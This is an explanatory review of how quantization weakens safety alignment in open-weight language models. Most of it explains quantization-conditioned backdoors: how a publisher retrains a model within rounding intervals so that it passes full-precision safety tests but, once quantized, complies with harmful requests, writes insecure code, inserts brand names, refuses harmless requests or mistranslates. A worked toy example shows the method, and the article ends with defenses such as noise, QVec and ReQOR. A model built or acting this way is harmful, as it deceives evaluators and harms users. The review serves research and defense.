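# Quantization can undo safety alignment in open-weight language models

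## What quantization is and what it ordinarily does to safety

Quantization, which rounds a language model's weights so that it runs on cheaper hardware, can weaken or undo its safety training. A publisher can also exploit the rounding by releasing a model that passes safety tests but behaves maliciously once a user quantizes it.

A language model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, usually billions of them. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen or Google's Gemma. Developers normally give these models safety alignment, which is training to refuse harmful requests and otherwise behave as the developer intends. They then test and publish the models at full precision, with 16 or 32 bits for each weight.

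Most people who run models on their own machines use a smaller copy of the model. Eight billion weights take 16 gigabytes at 16 bits and a little over 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, and the smaller copy is nearly as capable. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, published in January 2026, reports that security researchers and the scanning company Censys recorded about 175,000 internet-exposed computers running Ollama, a popular program for local models. Of the quantizations they observed, 72% were 4-bit formats and 19% were 16-bit weights. People who leave such a machine open to the internet may not be typical users, but typical users save just as much memory by using 4-bit weights.

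The simplest kind of rounding takes a block of weights, finds the largest absolute value in it, and lays an evenly spaced grid over the range. With N bits, the spacing is

Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

and each weight moves to the nearest multiple of Δ. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, give an example in which the largest weight is 200. At 4 bits the spacing is then 25, and every weight from −12.5 up to 12.5 becomes zero. At 8 bits the spacing is about 1.6. A rounding interval is the range of full-precision values of one weight that all round to the same quantized value, and in this scheme it is sixteen times as wide at 4 bits as at 8.

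Zero-shot quantization applies a fixed rounding rule. Common examples are LLM.int8(), NF4 and FP4, which are quick enough that users run them themselves while loading a full-precision model. Optimization-based quantization adjusts its rounding to the particular model to reduce error. GPTQ and AWQ do this using sample text, called calibration data, while the k-quants of the GGUF file format, such as Q4_K_M, fit scaling factors to each block of weights. Optimization takes longer, so a third party often does it once and uploads the file. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) traced downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and found a new layer of intermediaries who quantize and repackage other developers' work. One such account, lmstudio-community, accounted for 16.4% of downloads of newly created models in the year to August 2025.

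### Three meanings of the claim

"Quantization undoes alignment" can refer to an accident, in which rounding disturbs the weights enough that the model refuses less. It can also mean that rounding restores knowledge a developer tried to delete by "unlearning". Or it can refer to an attack called a quantization-conditioned backdoor. Egashira and colleagues at ETH Zurich showed in 2024 that a publisher can plant malicious behavior that stays hidden at full precision and appears after quantization.

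In a quantization-conditioned backdoor, the attacker publishes the model and a user completes the attack through routine compression. The prompt can be entirely innocent. In a jailbreak, by contrast, the attacker writes the prompt, and the weights stay as the developer published them. An ordinary backdoor responds to a particular phrase in the prompt, so anyone who knows the phrase can trigger it without changing the model. A user who removes the safeguards by fine-tuning, which is further training on new data, has chosen to do so. Ordinary rounding involves no attacker, but *Aligned but Fragile* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) classes it with hardware faults and random noise as a generic disturbance that may be enough to degrade safety.

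### Knowledge that comes back

Developers use unlearning to remove copyrighted text, private data or hazardous knowledge without retraining a model from scratch. In a 2025 ICLR paper, Zhang and colleagues tested whether the removal survives rounding. They took models trained on BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels, applied six unlearning methods, and then rounded the models' weights to 8 or 4 bits. Four of the six methods penalize damage to the model's other knowledge.

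With those four methods, the models retained on average 21% of the unwanted knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantization. The 83% is relative to the original model after the same quantization. In one Harry Potter case, unlearning cut the score for reciting the text from 99.8 to 13.0, and 4-bit quantization raised it to 75.6. Zhang and colleagues count this as 89% retention because quantization also lowers the original model's score, to 85.3. Measured against the original at full precision, retention is 76%. On that basis, the averages across their results fall to about 56% for recitation and 69% for factual questions. The recovery in recitation is still very large, and recitation is the cleaner evidence because a model not trained on the novels scored only 14.3 on it, compared with 28.9 on the questions.

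This happens because an unlearning method that tries to preserve everything else the model learned changes each weight very little. Unless a weight was already near the edge of its rounding interval, it stays inside, so the original and unlearned models round to almost the same numbers. *QUAIL* (2026) reports an overlap above 99.9% for standard methods at 4 bits. The narrower intervals at 8 bits preserve most of the change, and in Zhang and colleagues' tests the 8-bit models behaved much like the full-precision ones. At 4 bits, GPTQ and AWQ gave no more protection than plain rounding, presumably because calibration on general text doesn't identify the deleted knowledge as something to keep out.

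An obvious remedy is to move the weights further. Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate and changed only the parts of the network most involved in the unwanted knowledge. In the Harry Potter case above, this lowered the recitation score after 4-bit rounding from 75.6 to 16.4. But with another unlearning method, it cut the model's score on a truthfulness test from 35.1 to 0.2, and the results depended heavily on the settings.

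Later work suggests that this failure is specific to some unlearning methods. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) compares several methods after 4-bit rounding. Some leaked far more of the unlearned knowledge than before rounding, while RMU, which disrupts a model's internal representations of the unwanted topic, leaked less on all four measures. *KUDA* (2026), which also works on internal representations, reports no consistent recovery of the knowledge at 8 or 4 bits, including on a test of hazardous knowledge, though general ability declined somewhat at 4 bits. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) instead searches for weights that can shift slightly in any direction without restoring the forgotten knowledge.

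### Refusals lost by accident

Audits of ordinary chat models do not find that 4-bit rounding consistently undoes safety alignment. If alignment changed the weights as little as careful unlearning does, rounding would largely return these models to their unaligned state.

Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, built OpenMiniSafety, a set of 1,067 challenging safety questions, and had people judge 4,268 answers. They examined 66 quantized variants of four models, made with six methods. Four of the methods quantize a finished model, and the other two build the rounding into training. Both kinds could degrade safety, and the training-based ones did worse. No method was best across all benchmarks, models and bit widths, although some, such as AWQ at 4 bits, excelled at the precision they were designed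 for.

In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how often Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with harmful requests. At full precision, it complied with 0.3% of them. The table gives the rates after quantization. For the quantization methods that use data, the data were harmless conversations.

| Method | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWQ (no fine-tuning) | 10.5% | 17.4% | 29.5% | 38.6% |
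| AQLM (some fine-tuning) | 17.1% | 18.5% | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| LLM-QAT (trains all weights) | 15.1% | 16.9% | 25.4% | 36.9% |
| QLoRA (trains a small add-on) | 41.7% | 42.3% | 67.3% | 82.0% |
| Q-resafe repair | 1.6% | 1.8% | 5.9% | 12.4% |

(Chen and colleagues also report 42.4% for AWQ at 4 bits. That figure comes from a test with altered sampling settings, under which the full-precision model already complied with 18% to 30% of requests.)

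Much of this damage probably comes from fine-tuning rather than rounding. For the three methods that fine-tune, nearly all the safety loss at 4 bits is already present at 8, where rounding errors are far smaller. Fine-tuning is known to erode refusals by itself. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) includes a control in which models trained on text they had generated themselves, so that they went through the same procedure, including quantization, without new content. Safety fell only slightly, much less than it did with new data. The data also mattered in Chen and colleagues' tests, where including harmful examples raised compliance at 4 bits to between 53% and 85% across their two models.

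Their repair uses the full-precision model as a teacher. Both versions answer the same prompts, and training pushes the quantized model toward the full-precision answers and away from its own. To protect general ability, the procedure changes only the weights that score as most important for safety, and it rounds the changes to the same low precision. This reduced compliance at 4 bits to 1.8%, close to the original 0.3%, with little effect on general ability. However, reaching 1.8% required updating the top 60% of weights by that score. Updating only the top 20% left compliance at 13.9%.

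Quantization can even be used to repair alignment. Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Q-realign*, started from models that had lost alignment in fine-tuning. In an aligned model, harmful and harmless requests produce clearly separate patterns of internal activity, and fine-tuning blurs the two. Tan and colleagues tuned the adjustable settings of optimization-based quantization to preserve the activity for harmless requests while pushing the activity for harmful ones back across a boundary learned from the original aligned model. The average rate of harmful answers fell from 37.3% to 7.6%, while accuracy on a general knowledge test slipped from 47.9% to 47.2%. For a model with 7 billion weights, this took under 40 minutes on one consumer graphics card. The rounding was mild, to 8 bits, and the improvement came from the added safety objective, so the result gives no reason to expect ordinary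 quantization to restore alignment.

Two audits from June 2026 did not involve fine-tuning, yet their results still differed. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 combinations of model and format. In seven of eleven 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ copies, refusal rates fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while text quality held steady or improved, so a developer who checked only quality would have approved them. *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) analyzed about 322,000 responses from nine models and found that 4-bit AWQ left harmful compliance unchanged or lower in seven of them. The clear increase was in the weakest model, SmolLM3-3B, where harmful compliance rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

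Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, offers a reason for such disagreements. Kaya compared three small chat models with their 4-bit copies, prompt by prompt, and found two changes in opposite directions. When given the first words of a compliant answer, the 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content on 24.2% of requests, up from 18.0% for the original. The 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0%, but it also refused more harmless requests written in the same style. Random weight changes as large as the rounding error had an average effect close to zero, while scaling the real error up or down changed the behavior almost in proportion. So the effect depends on the exact pattern of the error, which differs between quantized copies of the same model. The refusal rate of Kadadekar's AWQ copy of Llama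 3.2 3B fell by 23 points, while Kaya's AWQ copy showed no significant change, although the two studies also used different prompts.

At 8 bits the accidental effect is usually too small to detect. Kaya found no significant shift, and the largest change among Kadadekar's 8-bit GGUF copies was 2.6 points. Chen and colleagues' 10.5% for AWQ is the exception. At 2 bits, losses above ten points are common. At 4 bits, which most people run, the effect ranges from no change to the 68-point loss, depending heavily on the method. Q4_K_M, which SentinelLABS saw on 48% of hosts, is among the mildest methods. It shifted neither of the two models on which Kaya tried it, and it moved refusals by at most 2.7 points in Kadadekar's six models, though one of those six failed the wider safety checks.

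## How a model can be safe in full precision and malicious once quantized

A quantization-conditioned backdoor relies on the same effect that defeats careful unlearning at 4 bits. The attacker makes a model malicious, then retrains it to behave well in full precision while keeping every weight within the range that rounds to the same quantized value, so the quantized model stays malicious.

*Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) presented the first such attack on large language models. The attacker can fine-tune an existing open-weight model, upload the result to a site such as Hugging Face, and study the common quantization methods, whose code is public. After the upload, the attacker has no control over whether users quantize the model, which method they use, or what prompts they write. So the attacker targets the most popular methods and hopes that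 whoever vets the model tests only the full-precision weights.

### The origin in image classifiers

Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2021), in *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks*, had already attacked image classifiers in a similar way. They planted an ordinary backdoor, a visual pattern that makes the classifier give the attacker's chosen label, and then hid it so that the 32-bit model ignored the pattern. Once they converted the model to 8 bits with TensorFlow Lite, Google's toolkit for running models on phones and small devices, the pattern worked almost every time. Four backdoor detectors found nothing in the 32-bit models. Google's team confirmed that adjusting the toolkit would not help, because the weakness comes from the general design of quantizing a model after training.

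Training a model to behave well at 32 bits and badly at 8 bits at the same time gave unstable results. Ma and colleagues succeeded by first training a classifier with a working backdoor, then removing the backdoor from the 32-bit version while preserving it in the 8-bit version.

Egashira and colleagues kept this order but made quantization the only trigger in their language models. They also calculated exactly how far each weight can move before its rounded value changes, whereas Ma and colleagues had used a penalty and a general limit on movement.

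### Many models, one quantized copy

The attacker first fine-tunes a model until it misbehaves both at full precision and after quantization, then calculates every weight's rounding interval. Finally, the attacker trains the full-precision model to behave well again, and after each training step moves any weight that has left its interval back to the interval's edge.

The zero-shot methods LLM.int8(), NF4 and FP4 differ only in their fixed lists of values that a weight can round to. The values lie between −1 and 1, and each method multiplies them by s, the largest absolute value in the block. If αⱼ is an entry in the list, the weights that round to s·αⱼ are those in the interval

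s·(αⱼ₋₁ + αⱼ)/2 < w < s·(αⱼ + αⱼ₊₁)/2

The boundaries lie halfway between neighboring values. At the two ends of the list, the interval stops at the value itself because no weight in the block is larger than s.

Suppose the largest weight is 0.8 and the list is −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The rounded weights can then only be −0.8, −0.4, 0, 0.4 or 0.8. Every weight between 0.2 and 0.6 becomes 0.4, and every weight between −0.6 and −0.2 becomes −0.4. Suppose also that the model is tiny and refuses a harmful request whenever three of its other weights add up to more than zero.

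| Version | Three weights | Total | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious model | 0.35, −0.45, −0.40 | −0.50 | Complies |
| Retrained model, published | 0.55, −0.25, −0.25 | 0.05 | Refuses |
| Either one after rounding | 0.4, −0.4, −0.4 | −0.4 | Complies |

The largest weight must not change during retraining, because it sets the scale for the whole block. If it grew from 0.8 to 1, the boundaries at 0.2 and 0.6 would move to 0.25 and 0.75, and a weight of 0.22 would then round to zero.

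As long as every weight stays inside its interval, the quantized model is guaranteed to stay exactly the same, however long the retraining lasts. An attacker can extend this guarantee to several quantization methods by keeping each weight where the methods' intervals overlap. The guarantee holds only if the user quantizes the published weights as they are, because fine-tuning them or adding noise first can push weights out of their intervals.

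The intervals may not contain a well-behaved model. If all three weights in the example had rounded to −0.4, their total could not rise above −0.6, and no retraining within the intervals would produce a refusal. Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, prove that two models with the same quantized copy can behave differently. Their proof shifts a single weight within its interval until the output changes, which is a much smaller change than making a malicious model pass safety tests. Only experiments can show whether a real model's intervals leave enough room for that.

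### The 2024 results

Egashira and colleagues tried three kinds of malicious behavior: writing insecure code, refusing harmless requests, and inserting the brand name McDonald's into answers. For each, they built one set of published weights to produce the behavior under all three zero-shot methods. "Secure code" in the table is the share of code completions in which an automatic checker found no vulnerability, so after quantization the attacker wants a low number there and high numbers in the other rows.

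| Behavior | Model | Original, full precision | Attacked, full precision | Attacked, LLM.int8() | Attacked, FP4 | Attacked, NF4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure code | StarCoder-1b | 64.1% | 79.8% | 23.5% | 25.7% | 26.6% |
| Secure code | StarCoder-3b | 70.5% | 82.6% | 2.8% | 7.2% | 5.6% |
| Secure code | StarCoder-7b | 78.1% | 77.1% | 12.7% | 19.3% | 16.1% |
| Secure code | Phi-2 | 78.2% | 98.0% | 18.5% | 17.9% | 22.2% |
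| Needless refusals | Phi-2 | 0.5% | 0.7% | 24.9% | 23.4% | 29.3% |
| Needless refusals | Gemma-2b | 0.2% | 0.7% | 25.9% | 39.1% | 30.5% |
| Brand insertion | Phi-2 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 43.4% | 35.7% | 45.3% |
| Brand insertion | Gemma-2b | 0% | 0.1% | 74.5% | 74.7% | 65.9% |
| Brand insertion | Phi-3-mini | 0.1% | 0.3% | 72.3% | 46.7% | 51.2% |

Three of the four coding models wrote safer code at full precision after the attack than before it. Someone using a security test to choose between the original StarCoder-3b and the attacked version would pick the attacked one.

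Most benchmark scores changed little. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Phi-3-mini scored 70.7 before the attack and 70.6 after it at full precision, and between 66.8 and 69.7 once quantized. Gemma-2b lost more, falling from 41.8 to about 36 at full precision. Ordinary instruction training on the same clean data had already lowered it to 38.7, so the attack accounts for perhaps half the loss.

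The table doesn't show how the original models behave after quantization, so some of the change could be ordinary rounding damage. Seo, Park and Park (2026) tested this in *ReQOR* on four other models, each with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. After quantization with the same three methods, the original models never inserted the brand name, needlessly refused at most 3.3% of requests, and complied with at most 2% of harmful ones. Rounding damage that small can't explain the results in the table.

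Egashira and colleagues also repeated the final stage on StarCoder-1b without the interval constraint. With the constraint, the full-precision model's secure-code rate was at least 53.2 points above that of any quantized copy. Without it, the smallest gap was −3.6 points, meaning that at least one quantized copy produced secure code slightly more often than the full-precision model. Unconstrained retraining had evidently moved enough weights across their boundaries to remove the malicious behavior from the quantized copies as well, so the constraint is needed to preserve that behavior.

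The attack works as well at 8 bits as at 4, although accidental safety loss at 8 bits is usually too small to detect. In a later test by the same group on Qwen2.5-3B, the average interval under LLM.int8() was about a tenth as wide as under NF4. Training within these narrower intervals still raised the attacked model's full-precision secure-code rate from 69.3% to 87.9%. The attack presumably works at 8 bits because training can coordinate tiny changes across billions of weights, whereas accidental rounding errors largely cancel out.

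Models with larger weights may be easier targets, because their rounding intervals are wider. Phi-2's intervals were almost twice as wide as StarCoder-1b's. The largest gap in secure code between the full-precision and quantized versions was 80.1 points for Phi-2 and 56.3 for StarCoder-1b. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from two models that also differ in size and training.

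### Removing refusals

The 2024 paper's attack on Phi-3-mini, which had been through safety training, made the model insert a brand name and did not target its refusals. The paper did not test whether quantization could make a model comply with harmful requests. The evidence that an attacker can use quantization to undo safety alignment came from two papers a year later.

Dong, Li and Guo presented an attack called Q-Misalign in *Durable Quantization Conditioned Misalignment Attack on Large Language Models* (ICLR 2025). They trained three chat models to comply with harmful requests, then trained the full-precision versions to refuse again while keeping the quantized weights fixed. In *Mind the Gap* (ICML 2025), Egashira, Staab and colleagues did the same to four models with the GGUF format Q4_K_M. The table shows the share of harmful requests each model complied with, using LLM.int8() results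 from Dong and colleagues and Q4_K_M results from *Mind the Gap*.

| Model | Format | Original, full precision | Attacked, full precision | Attacked, quantized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-Chat-1.8B | LLM.int8() | 7% | 3% | 94% |
| Gemma-1.1-2B | LLM.int8() | 5% | 6% | 95% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | LLM.int8() | 0% | 1% | 95% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Q4_K_M | 20.0% | 4.3% | 92.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Q4_K_M | 10.3% | 0% | 75.0% |
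| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Q4_K_M | 10.7% | 14.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Q4_K_M | 6.0% | 8.0% | 93.7% |

Dong and colleagues did include the missing control. They quantized the three original models, which then complied with 7%, 5% and 0% of requests. When they repeated the second step without holding the quantized weights in place, the quantized InternLM2's compliance fell from 94% to zero. Adding safety instructions and examples of good answers to the prompt did not protect the attacked models, which still complied with at least 95% of requests once quantized.

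Q-Misalign can target only one quantization format at a time, and it weakens when users fine-tune the model before quantizing it. Dong and colleagues tried to make the attack more durable by confining it to weights that matter more for safety than for ordinary tasks. When the models were fine-tuned on harmless instructions and then quantized, they still complied with 41% to 65% of harmful requests, compared with 13% to 29% for the 2024 method. But when InternLM2 was fine-tuned for five passes through the data, compliance fell to 11%, close to the 8% for the 2024 method.

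Seo and colleagues have since applied the 2024 method to refusals. At full precision, none of their four attacked models complied with any harmful request. After quantization, compliance averaged between 82% and 89%. Their brand insertion succeeded much less often than in the original paper, at 16% to 38%, so the success rate depends a good deal on the model and the behavior.

*Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026) presents a newer variant that is stronger but doesn't always stay hidden. In Seo and colleagues' tests, it raised brand insertion after quantization to between 55% and 99%. However, one attacked Qwen2.5-3B already complied with 23% of harmful requests at full precision. Gemma-2-2B models attacked to remove their refusals scored about 25 on MMLU at full precision, down from 56.6 for the clean model. Anyone who ran the benchmark would notice, because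 random guessing gets about the same score on MMLU's four-option questions.

### Spread to other formats

Zero-shot methods are easy to analyze because each interval depends only on the fixed list and the largest weight in the block. The GGUF k-quants fit their scaling factors to all the weights in a block, so changing one weight can shift the boundaries for the rest, which makes exact intervals impractical to compute. Egashira and colleagues used the rounding error to estimate narrower ranges within which most weights keep their rounded value. The quantized model is no longer guaranteed to stay the same, but the attack still works.

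They tested nine k-quant types, from 2 to 6 bits, on Llama-3.1-8B, using one set of published weights for all nine. The secure-code rate was 100% at full precision, up from 71.5% for the original model, but fell to between 11% and 44% after quantization. Brand insertion rose from under 1% to between 24% and 86%, and needless refusals from 1.6% to between 21% and 32%. A format that changes ordinary models little can still be vulnerable to the attack. Q4_K_M is among the formats that change them least, but under attack its secure-code rate was 36% and its brand insertion rate was 77%.

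If someone converts such a model to GGUF in good faith and uploads the file, they activate the backdoor and pass it on to people who never download the full-precision weights.

The estimated ranges worked unevenly on two other optimization-based methods, GPTQ and HQQ, the second of which needs no calibration data. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, brand insertion reached 40.2% with GGUF but only 1.3% with HQQ and 1.1% with GPTQ. The insecure-code attack transferred much better, lowering the secure-code rate from 88.4% to 13.0% with HQQ and from 96.0% to 42.6% with GPTQ. It is unclear why the two behaviors differ so much.

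*Widening the Gap*, an ICML 2026 paper, reports high success rates against AWQ, GPTQ and the GGUF I-quants, which use calibration data. Its attack makes a few weights very large, which causes others in the same block to round to zero. In the toy example, raising the largest weight from 0.8 to 8 would leave −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8 as the only possible values, so every weight between −2 and 2 would become zero. Earlier attackers had to know which small changes rounding would ignore. This attack instead makes rounding cause a large, predictable change, so it works against methods whose exact intervals are hard to calculate.

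Seo and colleagues tested the outlier attack on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, using the three zero-shot methods. It succeeded in eight of nine setups. In those eight, the malicious behavior appeared on none of the test prompts before quantization and on 68% of them afterwards. They did not test AWQ or GPTQ, so the evidence for those two methods still comes from the original paper.

The backdoor also works in translation models. Dardini and colleagues attacked two English-to-Ukrainian systems so that quantization made them swap friend and enemy in military messages. In testing, the full-precision versions never made the swap, while the quantized ones made it in up to 85% of cases. The messages were synthetic and formulaic, which may have made the swap easier to learn. Dardini and colleagues also tested what happens when the user picks a different quantization method from the one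 the attacker planned for. Whether the backdoor survived depended on both the method and the model, and the number of bits alone did not predict it.

In each of these attacks, the attacker has to persuade someone to adopt a complete set of altered weights. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) removes that requirement by hiding the attack in an adapter, a small add-on file that users load alongside a model they already trust.

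Most of the evidence comes from small models. Egashira and colleagues tested language models of 1 to 7 billion parameters in 2024 and 1 to 8 billion in 2025, and Dong and colleagues tested models of 1.8 to 7 billion. The 2024 paper left out models with 70 billion parameters because the group lacked the computing power. On StarCoder-1b, the interval constraint lengthened the final stage from 66 minutes to 84. An attacker with enough computing power to fine-tune a larger model could probably apply the constraint too, but these papers include no tests of whether the attack would work as well at that size.

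## Defenses and how well they work

The most direct defense is to test the quantized model before using it, which doesn't require knowing how an attack works. The person quantizing the model can also disrupt the rounding the attacker relied on, or correct the model after quantization.

### Testing the quantized model

In their 2024 paper, Egashira and colleagues advised users to evaluate a quantized model carefully before deploying it. They also urged platforms such as Hugging Face to check that models shared at full precision don't become malicious when quantized. They wrote that thorough evaluation and defense were "entirely absent" on popular platforms at the time.

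Testing the quantized model examines the weights the user will run, so it doesn't depend on how the attacker hid the behavior. It also catches accidental damage. The behaviors planted so far have not been subtle. The rarest in the 2024 experiments, Phi-2's needless refusals under FP4, appeared on 23% of requests, so someone who read 20 answers would have had a 99% chance of seeing at least one.

A user has to test only the format they run, but a platform would have to test the three zero-shot methods, nine or more k-quant types, GPTQ, AWQ and any new formats. An attacker can target a single format, so a model that passes in one may still be unsafe in another.

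Behavior that nobody anticipated is harder to test for. A set of harmful requests will expose a model that has stopped refusing, but not one that advertises a restaurant chain. Ordinary benchmarks don't help much either. After 8-bit quantization, the attacked StarCoder-3b scored 19.8 on HumanEval, which tests whether code works, close to the original model's 20.2, but nearly all its code in the security test was insecure. *AGENTQ* (Liu and Yan, 2026) reports backdoors that need both quantization and a cue in the input, so tests without the cue will miss them.

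Liu and Yan recommend running the same prompts through the full-precision and quantized versions and flagging any divergence. This requires no list of suspected behaviors, though the prompts still have to trigger the behavior. A divergence doesn't prove an attack, because ordinary 4-bit rounding can also change refusal rates by tens of percentage points. Either cause is a good reason not to deploy the quantized version.

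Egashira and colleagues also suggested that developers report how their models behave when quantized, and train them to have smaller weights, which would narrow the rounding intervals. Both measures could help when the developer is honest, but a malicious publisher can falsify the report and controls the final weights. The outlier attack in *Widening the Gap* even depends on making some weights very large.

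### Adding noise

The attacker needs particular weights to round in particular directions. In the toy example from the previous section, every weight between 0.2 and 0.6 rounds to 0.4. Adding a small random number to a published weight of 0.21 can push it below 0.2, so it rounds to 0 instead. With enough noise, such a weight rounds to 0 almost as often as to 0.4, and the average rounded value stays close to 0.21. Across billions of weights, the rounding errors largely cancel out and no longer add up to the malicious model.

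Egashira and colleagues tried this on the Phi-2 model they had attacked so that it would write insecure code. The noise level in the table is the standard deviation of the random numbers, and the scores are for the model after 8-bit quantization.

| Noise level | Secure code | HumanEval | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.5% | 43.6 | 36.9 |
| 0.0001 | 32.6% | 47.0 | 37.3 |
| 0.001 | 97.5% | 47.8 | 39.7 |
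| 0.01 | 98.8% | 13.8 | 17.7 |

Noise at a level of 0.001 removed nearly all of the planted behavior, and the model coded slightly better than the undefended quantized copy. At 0.01, the code was still secure by the checker's standard, but the model could hardly program.

The right noise level depends on the model. When Egashira and colleagues repeated the test with GGUF k-quants in 2025, Qwen2.5-3B needed noise of 0.001. For Llama-3.1-8B, 0.0001 was enough, and 0.001 noticeably reduced its general ability. The best level varied less between quantization formats than between models. They found these levels by trying several and measuring how much of the attack remained, and had no method for choosing one in advance.

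This is a problem because a defender who can measure the attack has already found it and can discard the model. A defender who knows nothing about the attack could add as much noise as possible without lowering benchmark scores too much. Among the noise levels tested, this rule would have picked an effective one for all three models, although neither paper tested the rule itself. Egashira and colleagues also warned that noise could have effects that benchmarks don't detect.

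### Changing which way weights round

Noise randomly changes how weights are rounded. A more selective defense, first used on image classifiers, changes the weights most likely to matter to the attack.

Li, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Nearest is Not Dearest*, reasoned that weights far from their rounded values give an attacker the most room to hide a backdoor. In classifiers with a quantization-conditioned backdoor, they reversed the rounding of the 10% of weights with the largest rounding errors, rounding up where the standard rule rounds down and vice versa. The backdoor almost stopped working. But at 4 bits, accuracy on ordinary images became erratic and could fall sharply, because the classifier also relied on some of those weights for its normal task.

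Their defense, EFRAP, therefore learns which weights to round in the opposite direction. It favors those with large rounding errors but penalizes any choice that changes a layer's output on a small set of ordinary images. In one 4-bit test, adding that penalty raised accuracy from 51% to about 85%. Across three attacks, two image collections and two bit widths, EFRAP cut the share of test inputs on which the planted behavior appears (the attack success rate) from at least 96% to at most 4.3%. General methods for removing backdoors were much less reliable. Fine-tuning the full-precision classifier on clean images worked against some attacks, but the attack by Ma and colleagues still had a 99% success rate in an 8-bit test.

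Li and colleagues also attacked their own defense, EFRAP, with a backdoor trained to survive when every weight rounds the opposite way. The backdoor succeeded 98.6% of the time under that rounding, but 1.7% of the time against EFRAP, which reverses the rounding of only some weights. This is encouraging, though an attacker who modeled EFRAP's actual choices might do better. In later tests on a small image network at 4 bits, EFRAP left 38.6% of one attack's success.

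Three defenses from 2026 apply similar ideas to language models. *Breaking the Rounding Trap* (Zheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents QuantGuard, which also learns to reverse high-error rounding. It is designed to keep the model's output probabilities and weights close to the originals, and it makes its changes before quantization, so users can keep their usual software. Zheng and colleagues tested six models with the three zero-shot formats and report that attack success fell to about the level of a clean model. The same group's FlipGuard skips the optimization and alters a chosen share of the weights with the largest rounding errors.

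The third defense, QVec, uses simple arithmetic. Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026), in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, start from the change that quantization makes to the weights. If W is the full-precision model and Q(W) the quantized one, the change is

δ = Q(W) − W

In an attacked model, adding δ turns good behavior into bad. QVec moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction and then quantizes the result:

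W′ = W − αδ

The number α sets the size of the correction. In the toy example, the published weights were 0.55, −0.25 and −0.25, which round to 0.4, −0.4 and −0.4. Rounding lowers each weight by 0.15, so δ is −0.15 for all three. With α at 0.5, the corrected weights are 0.625, −0.175 and −0.175, which round to 0.8, 0 and 0. Their total is above zero, so the quantized model refuses the harmful request.

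This is closer to EFRAP than it looks. When the allowed values are evenly spaced, an α of 0.3 changes the rounding of every weight whose error is more than about 77% of the largest possible error, and no others.

Yang and colleagues tested QVec on a Gemma-2B model that inserted a brand name into 80% to 93% of its answers once quantized. QVec lowered this rate to 0.07% in all three zero-shot formats, matching the full-precision model. The noise defense also lowered it to 0.07% in two of the formats, but only to 2.7% in the third. Under NF4, both defenses lowered the model's MMLU score by at least seven points.

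QVec had a clearer advantage on insecure code. After quantization, an attacked StarCoder-1B produced secure completions only 3% to 5% of the time. QVec raised this to between 77% and 90%, while noise raised it to between 48% and 67%, which Yang and colleagues consider inadequate. At 8 bits, however, the full-precision model produced secure code only 49% of the time, so noise had undone nearly all the harm that quantization caused. QVec reached 77%, probably because it pushes the weights past the published model, away from the malicious one.

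A defender still has to choose α. Yang and colleagues try several values and discard any that reduce accuracy too much. Among the rest, they prefer the value at which the attack succeeds least often. Measuring this requires examples of the attack.

### Restoring each layer's output

Seo and colleagues designed their defense, ReQOR, for someone who doesn't know whether a model has been attacked or what to look for. ReQOR leaves the quantized weights unchanged and adds a small correction to the output of each layer.

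ReQOR first gives the quantized model 50 harmless prompts and records the input that reaches each layer as the model writes its answers. It then passes each recorded input through both the full-precision and quantized versions of that layer and subtracts one output from the other. Because both versions receive the same input, the difference contains only the error introduced by that layer, not errors passed on from earlier layers.

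A layer's output is a list of perhaps thousands of numbers, and the differences tend to follow a few recurring patterns across that list. ReQOR finds the strongest patterns with singular value decomposition, a standard method for finding the main directions in a table of data. It then restores the full-precision output along those directions only. For an input z, with W the layer's full-precision weights and Ŵ its quantized ones, the repaired output is

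Ŵz + P(Wz − Ŵz)

where P keeps the part of the difference that lies along the chosen directions. The correction P(W − Ŵ) doesn't depend on the prompt, so ReQOR computes it once and stores it as an add-on. The user can then run the quantized model without keeping the full-precision one, and no step involves training.

Defenders can use harmless prompts to find out how to stop a model from answering harmful ones. Seo and colleagues found that attacked models showed larger differences than clean models even on harmless prompts, and that these differences were more concentrated in a few directions. In a Qwen2.5-3B model that inserted a brand name into 76% of answers, restoring the 32 strongest directions reduced the rate to zero, while restoring 32 random directions reduced it only to 64%. Prompts about mathematics or programming worked as well as general instructions in the three main test cases.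 In two harder cases, the 32-direction repair left the unwanted behavior at between 1% and 11%, depending on the prompts.

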